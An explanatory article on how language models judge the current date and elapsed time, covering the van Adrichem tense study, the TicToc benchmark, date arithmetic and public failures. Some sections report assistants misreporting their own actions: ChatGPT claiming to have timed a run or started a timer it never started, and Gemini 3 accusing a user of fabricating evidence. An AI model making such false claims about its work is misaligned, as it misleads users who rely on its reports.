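The second test is to ask the model what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers to get the declarative current year. They gave base models, which have not gone through post-training, unfinished sentences to complete instead, such as "Today, the year is".

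The grammar test worked well on 13 base models with 1 to 20 billion parameters and training data ending between September 2020 and December 2023. On average, the associative current year was 0.85 years from the cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. Four models switched tense in the right year, eight switched one or two years early, and one switched a year late.

Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of that came from one model, OLMo2-7B, which did not switch until January 2029 with this wording. Without that model, the average would be under five months.

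Facts were a much worse guide to the year than verbs. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked small OLMo2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. A model that names PyeongChang is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave an answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and a made-up answer for 15%. After the first step of post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and made up answers for only 5%.

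A model can switch tense in the right year and still name a prime minister who left office long before its cutoff. The old name may be more common in the training data than the new one, so the error doesn't show that the model has the wrong year.

### Where each year comes from

OLMo2 is useful for tracing the source of the two years because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. The model's pretraining used a large collection of web text first and then a smaller, more carefully chosen set. In samples of the data, Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often "In [year] there" preceded each verb and how often each year appeared in the same sentence as each tense.

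| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase in the data | 2020 | 2024 |
| Year and tense in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |

Each figure is the year at which the past tense stops being the more common tense. Both models' years were later when their data was more recent, and post-training barely changed their associative years.

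The declarative current year, by contrast, was not close to the 2023 cutoff at the end of pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger model's averaged 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model is trained on example requests and answers, both models named 2023 every time. The probability they assigned to the year they named rose from about 6% to more than 50%.

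Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on altered examples to find out what it contributed. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a consistent answer, but the year was 2021. When they added 200 to every four-digit number, the model answered 2223. Fine-tuning on question answering makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

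This offers a plausible explanation for Nano Banana's mistake. If most of the dated examples in a model's fine-tuning data come from 2024, the model may treat 2024 as the present even though its pretraining data runs well into 2025. Google does not publish the data, so it is unknown whether that happened.

The two years also depend on different computations inside the model. As OLMo2-7B processes "In 1960 there", it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a single direction in those numbers controls the tense at the last token of the year. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from a sentence about 2040, the model switched from "was" to a present or future verb. The replacement worked from the fourth layer to the twenty-second. Replacing the value along a random direction had no effect.

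They found nothing comparable for the direct question. Disabling parts of the model changed the year it gave, but the parts that mattered differed between wordings such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The model does not seem to store a single current year that it uses in both tests.

### Attempts to change it

Developers usually tell a model the current date by writing it into the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with a version of OLMo2-1B that they had fine-tuned to expect such a line. They gave it each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year, 351 years in all. The model named the right year in 94.6% of cases but switched tense at the right year in 1.7%. (Another table in the paper gives 94.0% and 2.0%.) A version without this fine-tuning named the right year about half the time and switched tense correctly in 1.4% of cases.

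The 1.7% success rate, six out of 351, makes the practical problem look worse than it is. The model's associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so all six successes must have been among the twelve target years in that range, a success rate of one half. The date in a real system prompt is normally within a year or two of the cutoff, rather than a distant year such as 1925, and for dates that close the result is mixed.

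Some larger models did better, but the problem remained. The figures below give the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Names the stated year | Switches tense at the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
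| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Performance does not improve steadily with model size. Part of the irregularity may come from the scoring. A model that switches tense one year off counts as a failure, and because the declarative year is an average of ten answers, a few stray answers are enough to cause a miss. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters. They did not test frontier models such as GPT-6 or Claude, and the results give no good basis for guessing how those would do.

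Changing the model's weights shifted the declarative year and the tense switch separately. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned on shifted dates for eight target years. The declarative year came within one year of every target, but the tense switch matched only one, 2029. When they directly edited selected weights to change the declarative year, it matched every target, but the tense switch stayed between 2020 and 2023. Edits aimed at tense brought the switch within six years of every target, but the model still named 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year.

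Suppose an assistant whose training ended in July 2025 has the current date, December 5, 2026, in its system prompt. It can correctly say what year it is, but when asked when the next Winter Olympics are, it says they will take place in Milan and Cortina in February 2026. Those Games are over, and the next ones are in the French Alps in 2030. The assistant had the date in its context and had learned about both Games in training, but it answered as people would have in 2025.

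A public failure fits this pattern if the right year was available to the assistant and its reply still treated an earlier year as the present. Nobody has run the grammar test on the assistants involved, so even a failure that fits may have a different cause.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known argument with an assistant about the date took place on November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access to the model and told it the date. As BusinessGhana recounts, the model's pretraining data stopped in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The model accused him of trickery, called the material AI-generated, and listed details in the images as supposed evidence that they were fake.

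Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, the model found the same news itself and accepted it. The model has no internal clock, but it wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

The two-notions finding does not explain why Karpathy's messages failed to change the year Gemini 3 gave. That was its declarative year, which van Adrichem and colleagues found to be the easy one to change. The difference probably lies in who supplied the evidence. In their experiment, the year was in a system prompt and nothing contradicted it. Karpathy supplied it as a user, in a conversation that already contained the model's accusations. The weights were the same before and after the search tool was turned on, so the change must have come from the context, where the same facts now appeared as search results.

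Traces of the problem remained after the release. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model gave the right name, but in its written reasoning beforehand it took search results dated 2026 for satire or an alternate reality. In another conversation the context gave the date as February 12, 2026, and the model took this as another sign that it was being tested. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, but it had used much of its reasoning to treat the news as hypothetical.

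These cases are closer to the pattern. The right date was in the context and the reply used it, but the reasoning still ran as if the present were 2024. There are other possible explanations. Developers train models to be suspicious of web pages that contain planted instructions, and also train and test them on artificial scenarios. Either could lead a model to call surprising news fake, whatever year it takes as the present.

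### Denying events after the cutoff

On Saturday, January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, *WIRED* asked several AI assistants why. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and Perplexity also denied the event. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

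*WIRED* called the wrong answers expected behavior, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so it is more likely that ChatGPT had not searched when *WIRED* asked. Software decides for each question whether a search is worth the cost and delay, and the companies do not disclose how. A Perplexity spokesperson told *WIRED* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so devoted less computing power to it.

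The missing search explains why the assistants lacked the news, but not why they denied it. If a model's data ends in September 2024, the absence of an event from that data is strong evidence that it didn't happen in August 2024, but no evidence about whether it happened in January 2026. The assistants could accurately have said "I have no information about that." Inferring "That didn't happen" is reasonable only if the present is close to the cutoff.

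To that extent, the denial resembles one from a model stuck in its training period. But a model with the right year could still deny the capture because it gives such an event a low probability. Perplexity correctly replied that Maduro was still president as of late 2025, then suggested that the user had come across misinformation. Columbia Journalism Review argues that replies like this may persuade people that someone has manipulated them.

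One remedy is to tell the model about particular events. In August 2026, Willison (2026) published part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. In it, Anthropic states that it released two other models on June 9, suspended access to them on June 12 to comply with US export controls, and restored access on July 1, all after Opus 5's cutoff. Anthropic instructs the model to confirm the suspension if a user asks about it and not to deny it. This works for an event that Anthropic expects users to raise, but a prompt can't cover everything that happens after a cutoff, including small changes such as a pharmacy's new hours.

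Most errors about recent changes are less obvious than a denial. In early July 2026, Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* (2026) put 50 questions to 15 assistants in German and English. For the 44 questions whose answers had recently changed, roughly one reply in six was wrong, and the wrong replies gave the older fact. We would expect such errors from a model that assumes an earlier year, but also from one that has the year right and relies on old facts in its weights or on old web pages.

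### "Is 2027 next year?"

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results, have repeatedly got the year wrong. In May 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that they gave a confident wrong answer when asked whether it was 2025. Google corrected this within two days and promised an update to address that type of issue. One of the replies collected by Search Engine Land (2025) cited "a calendar" and gave the date as May 28, 2024. The article appeared around May 29, 2025, so the year was wrong but the day was right or nearly right. A day that close could have come from the training data only by luck, though the year might have come from there. Alternatively, both might have come from an old calendar page.

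The problem recurred in January 2026. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) describes a screenshot in which an AI Overview denied that 2027 was next year and said that 2026 was. Both statements would have been true in 2025, so a wrong current year is enough to explain the reply.

About a week later, Landymore (2026) asked the same question for *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*. The answer correctly gave the current year as 2026, but said that next year was 2028 and that 2027 came after it. That order is wrong whatever the current year is, so the error is a failure to count rather than a mistake about the present. Another AI Overview gave the current year as 2025 "as of early 2026".

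Landymore also tried other assistants. Gemini 3 answered correctly, while the free version of ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both began with "No" and then corrected themselves. Of all these cases, Claude's reply comes closest to the split between the two years. It denied that 2027 was next year, stated that the date was January 15, 2026, concluded that next year would be 2027, and changed its answer. Claude had the date from the start, but its "No" could have come from a habit learned from text written before 2026, when 2027 was not next year.

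The order in which the model writes its answer and its reasoning may matter just as much. A model that begins with "No" has answered before writing out any reasoning, and the correction came only after the two years appeared side by side. The grammar test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures the verbs a model uses after a year, not its answers to yes-or-no questions.

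AIChief, summarizing a report in *The Verge*, says that in mid-2026 AI Overviews still sometimes placed 2027 two years away, and that they had cited old Instagram and Reddit posts making fun of the same error. Such posts are another possible source of the mistake, because a system that retrieves them can repeat the error even if the model has the right year.

Some accounts of the January errors add that AI tools gave April 20 as the date of Easter 2026. Easter fell on April 5 that year, and April 20 was the 2025 date. Landymore does not mention Easter, and the claim has weaker support than the one about next year. If an assistant did give that date, it may have answered for the wrong year or copied a bad source. A 2026 calendar from Dalhousie University appears to put Easter on April 20, and it lists Ramadan as March 1 to March 29, which were also the 2025 dates. Checking the weekday would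 have exposed the error, since Easter is always a Sunday and April 20, 2026 was a Monday.

### A favorite timestamp

Example code often needs a timestamp even when nobody has asked for one, and if the context contains no date, the model makes one up. In *Why is 2024-01-15T10:30:00Z in 138,000 GitHub files?*, the blogger Iain (2026) searched GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, for one such timestamp, the string for 10:30 a.m. UTC on January 15, 2024. On December 5, 2026, GitHub's search estimated that it appeared in 137,856 files. The same minute on January 14 appeared in 777 files, and on January 16 in 2,004.

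Midnight on January 1, 2024 is even more common, appearing in about 305,000 files, but a programmer might choose it to mean the start of the year. There is no obvious reason to choose 10:30 on a Monday in mid-January. Iain checked when the line first appeared in 180 of the files, and the earliest date was January 20, 2025, so it is unlikely that everyone had copied an old manual.

To find out which models write it, Iain searched about half a million published answers from LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and ignored any timestamp the user had typed. The string did not occur in the answers from mid-2024. It occurred four times in a set from 2025, three times in answers from Claude Opus 4 and once in an answer from Claude Sonnet 4. In later sets, it also occurred in answers from Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models from other companies, Qwen 3.5 and Laguna.

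Iain does not conclude that Claude started it. There are few answers, and the earliest copy on GitHub is about four months older than Claude 4, so something else must have written the string first. The later models could have picked it up from Claude's output or from the copies on GitHub. The file count doesn't measure errors, because about half of the copies are in documentation, where an invented date is only an example.

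Other models also repeat particular dates. Of 75 answers in which Gemini 2.5 made up a timestamp, 21 used 10:30 on October 27, 2023. Grok 3 repeatedly gave dates at the beginning of that month.

These dates resemble the associative or declarative current year, but they are only guesses. A model writes January 2024 in a sample timestamp because the date is familiar and nothing in the context points to a better one, not because it takes that to be the current date. DeepSeek-V3's "01-01" for Kalai's birthday was the same kind of guess, not something it had learned. The timestamp becomes a confident error only when a program or a person takes it for the real time.

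Information in the context easily overrides the invented date, unlike the verb tenses in OLMo2-1B. On the day of the count, Iain asked two coding assistants, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for examples with timestamps. The software around both models supplies the date, and every timestamp they wrote was dated December 5, 2026. When asked for a sample order, Codex still placed it at exactly 10:30.

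## How an assistant learns the time and notices that time has passed

Every assistant has to get the date and time from the software around its model, as Claude Code and Codex did. The model computes nothing between messages, so a reply after five days looks the same as one after five seconds unless something in the context shows how much time has passed.

In November 2025, *The Verge* reported that ChatGPT could not reliably give the time of day. OpenAI explained that its models have no built-in access to the current time and that ChatGPT has to search for it. Every phone and laptop that runs ChatGPT has a clock, but the model was not connected to it. Developers can make this connection in several ways, which differ in what information they supply and how long it stays correct.

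### A date line in the system prompt

The simplest way to tell an assistant the date is to write it at the top of the context. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026) reproduces an old model's prompt as of May 29, 2026. The prompt has the words "The current date is" near the top, followed by a slot that the software fills in. It then lists August 2023 as the date the model's knowledge was last updated, with an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from the current date. Without the date line, the model would have no sign that almost three years had passed.

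The newer prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a similar slot. In that prompt, Anthropic also instructs the model not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff that it cannot verify without a search. A model that followed this rule would not have replied "That didn't happen" when asked about the capture of Maduro.

The "currentDateTime" slot may hold only the date, despite its name. alespignaNT (2026), in *System Prompt*, posted an unofficial copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 in which the line reads "Friday, February 06, 2026", with no time of day. An assistant in Minneapolis given only the date could tell that the pharmacy's Saturday hours apply, but not whether 6 p.m. had passed.

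A date line can also become outdated. Anthropic has said that its apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. If a user returns on Monday to a conversation that began on Friday, and the software has not updated the line, the assistant will answer as if it were still Friday. This can be worse than having no date, because the model has apparently good evidence for the wrong answer and little reason to decline to answer.

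Updating the line can add delay. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the system stores the results of a model's computations on earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to repeat them. If the software changes the earlier text, those results become invalid, and recomputing them takes time. The explanation concerns how ChatGPT's voice mode shortens long conversations, but changing a date near the top of the context would have a similar effect. A line with only the date needs to change once a day, while one that included the minute would need to change before almost every message.

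A bare API call has no date line unless the developer adds one. When a user asks "What is tomorrow's date?" in the app, Claude can work out the answer from the date line. If a developer sends only that question through the API, the same model has to abstain or guess, and a guess will probably reflect whichever year it learned to name in training. Whether Claude knows the date can therefore depend on how someone is using it.

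Even in the app, outsiders can't be sure what the model receives. For current models, Anthropic publishes the version of the prompt used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used in other chats.

### Timestamps, clocks and searches

The software can put the time at the start of each new message instead of updating a line at the top. Nothing earlier in the context changes, so the stored computations remain valid. A full timestamp such as "[2025-12-04T10:22:44Z]" has 22 characters, which is about six tokens at the average for English text. The actual number is probably higher because models tend to split long strings of digits. Over 200 messages, the timestamps add well over a thousand tokens.

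A timestamp correctly records when a message arrived, but even the latest one can mislead an assistant about the current time. If the assistant works for an hour after the user's last message, its most recent timestamp is an hour old when it replies, unless the software also stamps the results of tool calls. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) lists other weaknesses: the software can omit timestamps, a user's text can contradict them, and a long context can bury them.

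A clock tool gives the model the exact time. A tool that runs code can also read the clock of the computer it runs on, though that clock may be set to a different time zone from the user's. The result starts to go out of date as soon as it enters the context. Each call also delays the reply, which matters most in a spoken conversation, and the model has to initiate it.

A web search is an indirect way to find out the time. If the search program saved a page an hour ago, a clock on that page is an hour slow. Search works much better for facts that change over days or months, such as opening hours. It also depends on the model deciding to search. What a model learned in training is never enough to tell the time of day, but as Columbia Journalism Review explains, a model may wrongly infer that its training is enough to answer a question.

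| Method | What it supplies | How it goes out of date | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date line | The date, and sometimes the time, when the software wrote it | Wrong after midnight unless the software updates it | Recomputing the context after each update |
| Timestamp on each message | The time of every message, and so the gaps between them | The latest one ages while the assistant works | Extra tokens in every message |
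| Clock or code tool | The exact time of the call | Ages from the moment of the call | A delay for each call |
| Web search | Recent information, and sometimes the time | Pages may be old when the search returns them | A longer delay and more computing |

### A seat that was free at nine

Suppose a user asks a theater's assistant at 9:00 whether seat F12 is available for that evening's show. The assistant checks the booking system, which returns "free", and tells the user that the seat is available. Another customer buys the seat at 11:30. At 14:00 the user asks in the same conversation, "Is F12 available tonight?" The assistant finds the earlier result in its context and replies, "Yes, F12 is available."

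The assistant based its answer on a reliable source it had consulted in the same conversation, but the answer had been false for two and a half hours.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, call this problem temporal blindness, which they define as an agent's inability to account for the real time that passes between the user's messages and its own actions. An agent is an assistant that uses tools to carry out tasks. The seat is an example of relying too much on an old result. Agents can also rely on old results too little, for instance by looking up the radius of the Earth a second time, which wastes time and money but doesn't produce a false answer.

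A date line wouldn't help with the seat, because it is the same at 9:00 and at 14:00. A clock tool would give the current time, but the model also needs the time when the booking system returned "free", which the result may not include. Timestamps on every message and result would provide both. A second call to the booking system would give the right answer without a clock, so the outcome depends on whether the assistant decides to check again.

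That decision depends on how likely the fact is to have changed and how much a wrong answer would cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any given hour that someone buys F12. The chance that it is still free after *t* hours is then

0.9^t

which is about 99.5% after three minutes and 59% after five hours. If a false "yes" is 20 times as bad as the delay of another check, the assistant should check whenever the chance of a sale is above one in 20, or 5%. That happens after about 29 minutes.

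To make this kind of judgment, an assistant needs to know how much time has passed and roughly how quickly seats sell. A timestamp gives it only the elapsed time. If the booking system is down, the assistant can still avoid a confident error by replying that F12 was free at 9:00 and may have sold since.

### The TicToc experiment

Cheng and colleagues built a dataset called TicToc to test how well models make this decision. It covers 76 scenarios. In 29 of them, the information changes slowly or not at all, as with airline baggage rules. In another 25, it changes from time to time, as with hotel availability, and in the other 22, it can change within seconds or minutes, as with live auction prices.

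The researchers wrote example conversations by hand and had GPT-4o generate more in the same style. Automatic filtering and human inspection left 1,864 conversations. Each ends with a question that the assistant could answer either from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. In some, the user asks for the same information again or asks whether a booking went through. In others, the user repeats a request that failed earlier, where an old "sold out" result can mislead the assistant as much as an old "free" result can.

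Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. The typical waits depend on the scenario:

| How fast things change | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| From time to time | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Within seconds or minutes | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

This gives 5,592 cases. At least five people judged each one, choosing between answering directly, calling the tool, or leaning one way or the other. Cheng and colleagues scored these choices from 0 for a direct answer to 3 for a tool call and kept only the cases with an average below 0.5 or above 2.5. That left 3,016. In 1,112 of them people wanted a new check, and in 1,904 they did not. (The paper swaps the two cutoffs when it reports these counts, presumably by mistake.)

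The filter removed 46% of the cases, so people often had no clear view on whether the assistant should check. The models' scores cover only the clear cases. The judges also decided what seemed sensible, not whether the information had changed.

### What the score means

Because most of the remaining cases need no check, an assistant that never checked would agree with people 63% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Cheng and colleagues work out the agreement separately for the two groups and average the results:

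score = ½ × (share of needed checks made + share of needless checks avoided)

This measure is called the normalized alignment rate. An assistant scores 50% if it never checks, always checks, or decides at random whether to check.

| Behavior | Checks when people want a check | Checks when people do not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always checks | 100% | 100% | 50% |
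| Tells the cases apart somewhat | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| Agrees with people every time | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The score equals 50% plus half the difference between the two checking rates. A model that scores 65% therefore checks only 30 percentage points more often when people want a check than when they don't.

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and several from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. A low score was to be expected, because the three versions of a conversation were identical without timestamps, and a model that always responds the same way to the same text makes the same decision in all three. If people want a check after three hours but not after three seconds, that model must get one of them wrong.

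With timestamps on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen models improved noticeably, but none scored above 65%. Most models made more tool calls in both groups, but they became only slightly better at choosing when to check.

Arithmetic was not the main obstacle. A separate test added the elapsed time in words, such as "2 minutes passed", so the models had nothing to subtract. Most did no better than with timestamps alone, and the few that improved gained at most 4 points.

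Cheng and colleagues found that the models also checked more often in long conversations, even when the gaps in time were similar. The models may have used the number of messages as a rough sign of how old the information was. That would fail in the theater seat example, where five hours can pass between two messages.

### Why reasoning and reminders helped little

Writing out reasoning before the reply made almost no difference to the Qwen3 models. The most likely explanation is that they rarely reasoned about time. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning passages contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word related to time. Other studies have found that models can do quite well on questions explicitly about time, but in TicToc the question is about a seat or a price, and the model has to notice that time matters.

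Some models also acted against their own reasoning. The Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters often reasoned that it could answer directly but then called the tool anyway, and this mismatch accounted for 61% of its needless checks. In the models with 8 billion parameters or more, it accounted for less than 8%, so it can't explain the larger models' low scores.

A general reminder in the system prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to call a tool and when not to clearly helped o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the other models. A developer who adds instructions about time to the system prompt therefore needs to test them on the particular model.

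### What training achieved

Training on the task itself worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models with up to 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The training gave the most weight to cases where people agreed most strongly.

All five models improved by a large margin. They trained on 50 scenarios and were tested on the other 26, which included train delays and movie showtimes, so they had not simply memorized which topics need a check.

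Siavoshian and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different experiment. In their benchmark, the model reads a description of a situation and picks an action from a fixed list. The right action depends on elapsed time, which determines, for example, whether a stored result has expired or a background job has finished. They added a small set of weights to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained only those.

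They supplied the elapsed time either as text in the prompt or as a number fed directly into the model's internal computations:

| How the model received the time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As text, after training | 98.9% |
| As a hidden number, after training | 93.1% |
| Hidden number removed | 55.1% |
| Hidden number swapped for a wrong one | 33.2% |

The drop with a wrong number shows that the model was using the time it received and had no defense against a wrong clock. With the hidden number, accuracy was only about 51% on a kind of problem absent from training, involving usage limits that reset after a set period.

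Plain text was the better way to supply the time, so the poor results with timestamps in TicToc are probably due more to a lack of suitable training than to the format. But a score near 99% on ChronoState does not mean that training would produce the same result on TicToc, because ChronoState's answers follow from fixed rules, while a model in TicToc has to judge how quickly a hotel fills up.

It is also unclear how the best current models would do on TicToc. Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced theirs several times since.

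### Timers that never started

An assistant can also claim to have measured time when it has not. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* describes a video in which Husk, a comedian who posts tests of AI models, asks ChatGPT's voice mode to time a one-mile run. ChatGPT made up a time and then insisted that it had timed the run.

In April 2026 the interviewer Laurie Segall showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He called the problem "a known issue", said that the voice model had no way to start a timer, and guessed that it would take "maybe another year" for this to work well. Husk then played Altman's comments to ChatGPT, which replied, "I definitely have a time capability." Husk asked it to time another mile and declared the mile finished almost at once. ChatGPT gave 7 minutes and 42 seconds, which is a believable time for a mile but far longer than had passed.

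Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence* describes a reporter's similar experience. She asked ChatGPT for a ten-minute timer while baking cookies, and it replied that it had started one and would let her know when the time was up. Half an hour later, it still hadn't told her. When she questioned it, it assured her that it had timed the ten minutes.

A false claim to have started a timer can do more harm than a wrong time of day, because the user stops watching the clock. The cause is probably much the same as for other made-up answers. "I've started a timer" is a natural reply to a request for one, and the model can write it whether or not a timer exists. Only a tool call can start a timer, and ChatGPT's voice mode had no tool for doing so.

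These reports show that assistants make false claims about their own actions, but not how often. TicToc measured how often Qwen models decided in their reasoning to call a tool and then answered without calling it. This happened in 3% of cases with the smallest model and in fewer than 0.4% with each of the others. Cheng and colleagues did not report whether any of those answers claimed that a check had taken place.

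### What has changed since

Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing GPT‑Live* that the voice mode in these tests used a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI replaced the voice mode's model with a new generation of voice models, GPT-Live, on July 8, 2026.

The older voice models waited for the user to stop speaking and then processed what they had heard. GPT-Live processes sound continuously, even while it is speaking, and decides many times per second whether to talk, wait or call a tool. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), this helps it keep "a better sense of time". That is plausible, since a stream of sound grows at a fixed rate and could serve as a rough clock. But the tests described in the announcement cover science questions, web research, customer support and the quality of conversation, not timekeeping.

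GPT-Live can also pass harder questions, including web searches, to a larger model. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* that OpenAI added its GPT-6 models in September and let the voice mode use plugins for services such as email and calendars. A calendar plugin can tell the assistant when the user's next appointment is, but this is a different task from timing ten minutes.

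OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page that covers the newer GPT-Live-1.1, still advises users to check answers that depend on the date or time. Voice uses the time zone of the user's device or browser to interpret "today" and "tomorrow". Neither the help page nor the July announcement mentions a timer, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the problem Altman described.

Other parts of ChatGPT do keep time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), free users have been able since August to schedule up to three active tasks, each of which runs once or at most once a day. The software tracks the time and starts each task. The schedule is flexible, so it would not be much use for timing baking, but it shows that a product can act at a later time without the model having to count the time itself.

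### The model or the product around it

Altman's explanation suggests that the timer is a missing feature, which is partly true. A model that receives no information about time can't measure ten minutes, however much it is trained. Likewise, the developer of an API application is responsible for a missing date line.

The missing timer doesn't explain the false claim, though. ChatGPT could have replied that it had no timer, and the reporter would have used the one on her oven. Adding a timer would make this claim true but leave the model just as likely to claim some other ability it lacks. TicToc also suggests the model is at fault, since most models used elapsed time poorly even when the software stated it outright.

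The product can still make up for some of the model's weaknesses. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code over a language model for simple expiry checks because code is more reliable and easier to inspect. The theater's developer could make every seat result expire after ten minutes, when the software would remove it from the context or call the booking system again. The assistant could then answer correctly at 14:00 without noticing that five hours had passed.

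Fixed lifetimes work well for an assistant that only sells theater tickets. A general assistant handles many kinds of facts, and people had no clear preference in almost half of the TicToc cases. Short lifetimes for everything would cause many needless checks, while with long ones the assistant would offer seats that had already been sold. A general assistant therefore needs a model that can judge when to check.

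Software can also guard against false claims of having checked. The system records every tool call, so a program could compare the reply with the record and block "I've just checked" when the assistant made no call. Users usually can't see that record, and asking the assistant whether it checked is a poor substitute, as Husk found when he asked ChatGPT about its timer.

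## Counting days and reading calendars

An assistant that has today's date still has to calculate with it to answer a question such as when a 90-day return period ends. A tester can tell whether a wrong answer came from the wrong starting date or from faulty arithmetic by including the starting date in the question. The answer to "What date is 90 days after Sunday, December 6, 2026?" doesn't depend on today's date, so an assistant that gets it wrong has miscalculated.

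Assistants also make the opposite error, counting correctly from the wrong date. Suppose a user asks on December 6, 2026, "What date is it in 90 days?" and the assistant answers "March 6, 2026", which is nine months in the past. The assistant counted 90 days from December 6, 2025.

### Ninety days from a Sunday

The right answer is Saturday, March 6, 2027. A person can find it by hand by counting off the days of each month in turn, then working out the weekday separately.

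| Step | Calculation | Possible slip | Answer after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of December | 31 − 6 = 25 days, which leaves 65 | Counting December 6 as day one | Friday, March 5 |
| January | 65 − 31 = 34 | Giving January 30 days | Sunday, March 7 |
| February | 34 − 28 = 6 | Treating 2027 as a leap year | Friday, March 5 |
| March | The sixth day is March 6 | | |
| Weekday | 90 = 12 × 7 + 6, and six days after a Sunday is a Saturday | Rounding 90 days up to 13 weeks | "Sunday, March 6" |

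Checking the weekday on a calendar would reveal only the last slip, because March 6, 2027 isn't a Sunday. The other wrong answers give the right weekday for the wrong date. Two slips can also cancel out, so a model that counts 30 days in January and 29 in February still arrives at the correct date, March 6.

A shortcut works here too. Ninety days is roughly three months, and three months after December 6, 2026 is March 6, 2027. The shortcut is exact here because December, January and February 2027 have 31, 31 and 28 days, which add up to 90. For 90 days after March 6, 2027, the shortcut gives June 6, but the right answer is June 4. For 90 days after December 6, 2027, it is a day late because 2028 is a leap year. A developer who tests an assistant only on the December 2026 question can't tell whether the model counted the days or used the shortcut.

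Counting December 6 as day one is sometimes correct. Some contracts count the day of signing, which makes March 5 the ninetieth day. A calendar doesn't show which rule applies, so the assistant has to find the rule or state which one it used.

A written date can also be ambiguous. "6/12/2026" means December 6 in Britain and June 12 in the United States. One set of test questions asks for the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025 and accepts both December 17, 1997 and November 18, 1997, because the starting date could be May 4 or April 5.

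### How tokens split a date

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits dates without regard to where the year ends and the month begins. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of "20250312", or March 12, 2025, which becomes "202", "503" and "12". The middle piece joins the last digit of the year to the month. Split the same way, "20261206", or December 6, 2026, becomes "202", "612" and "06".

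To measure the damage, they compare a tokenizer's pieces with a reference version that keeps the year, month and day whole. The date fragmentation ratio is

F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × delimiter + 0.05 × (N − N_b) + 0.30 × θ

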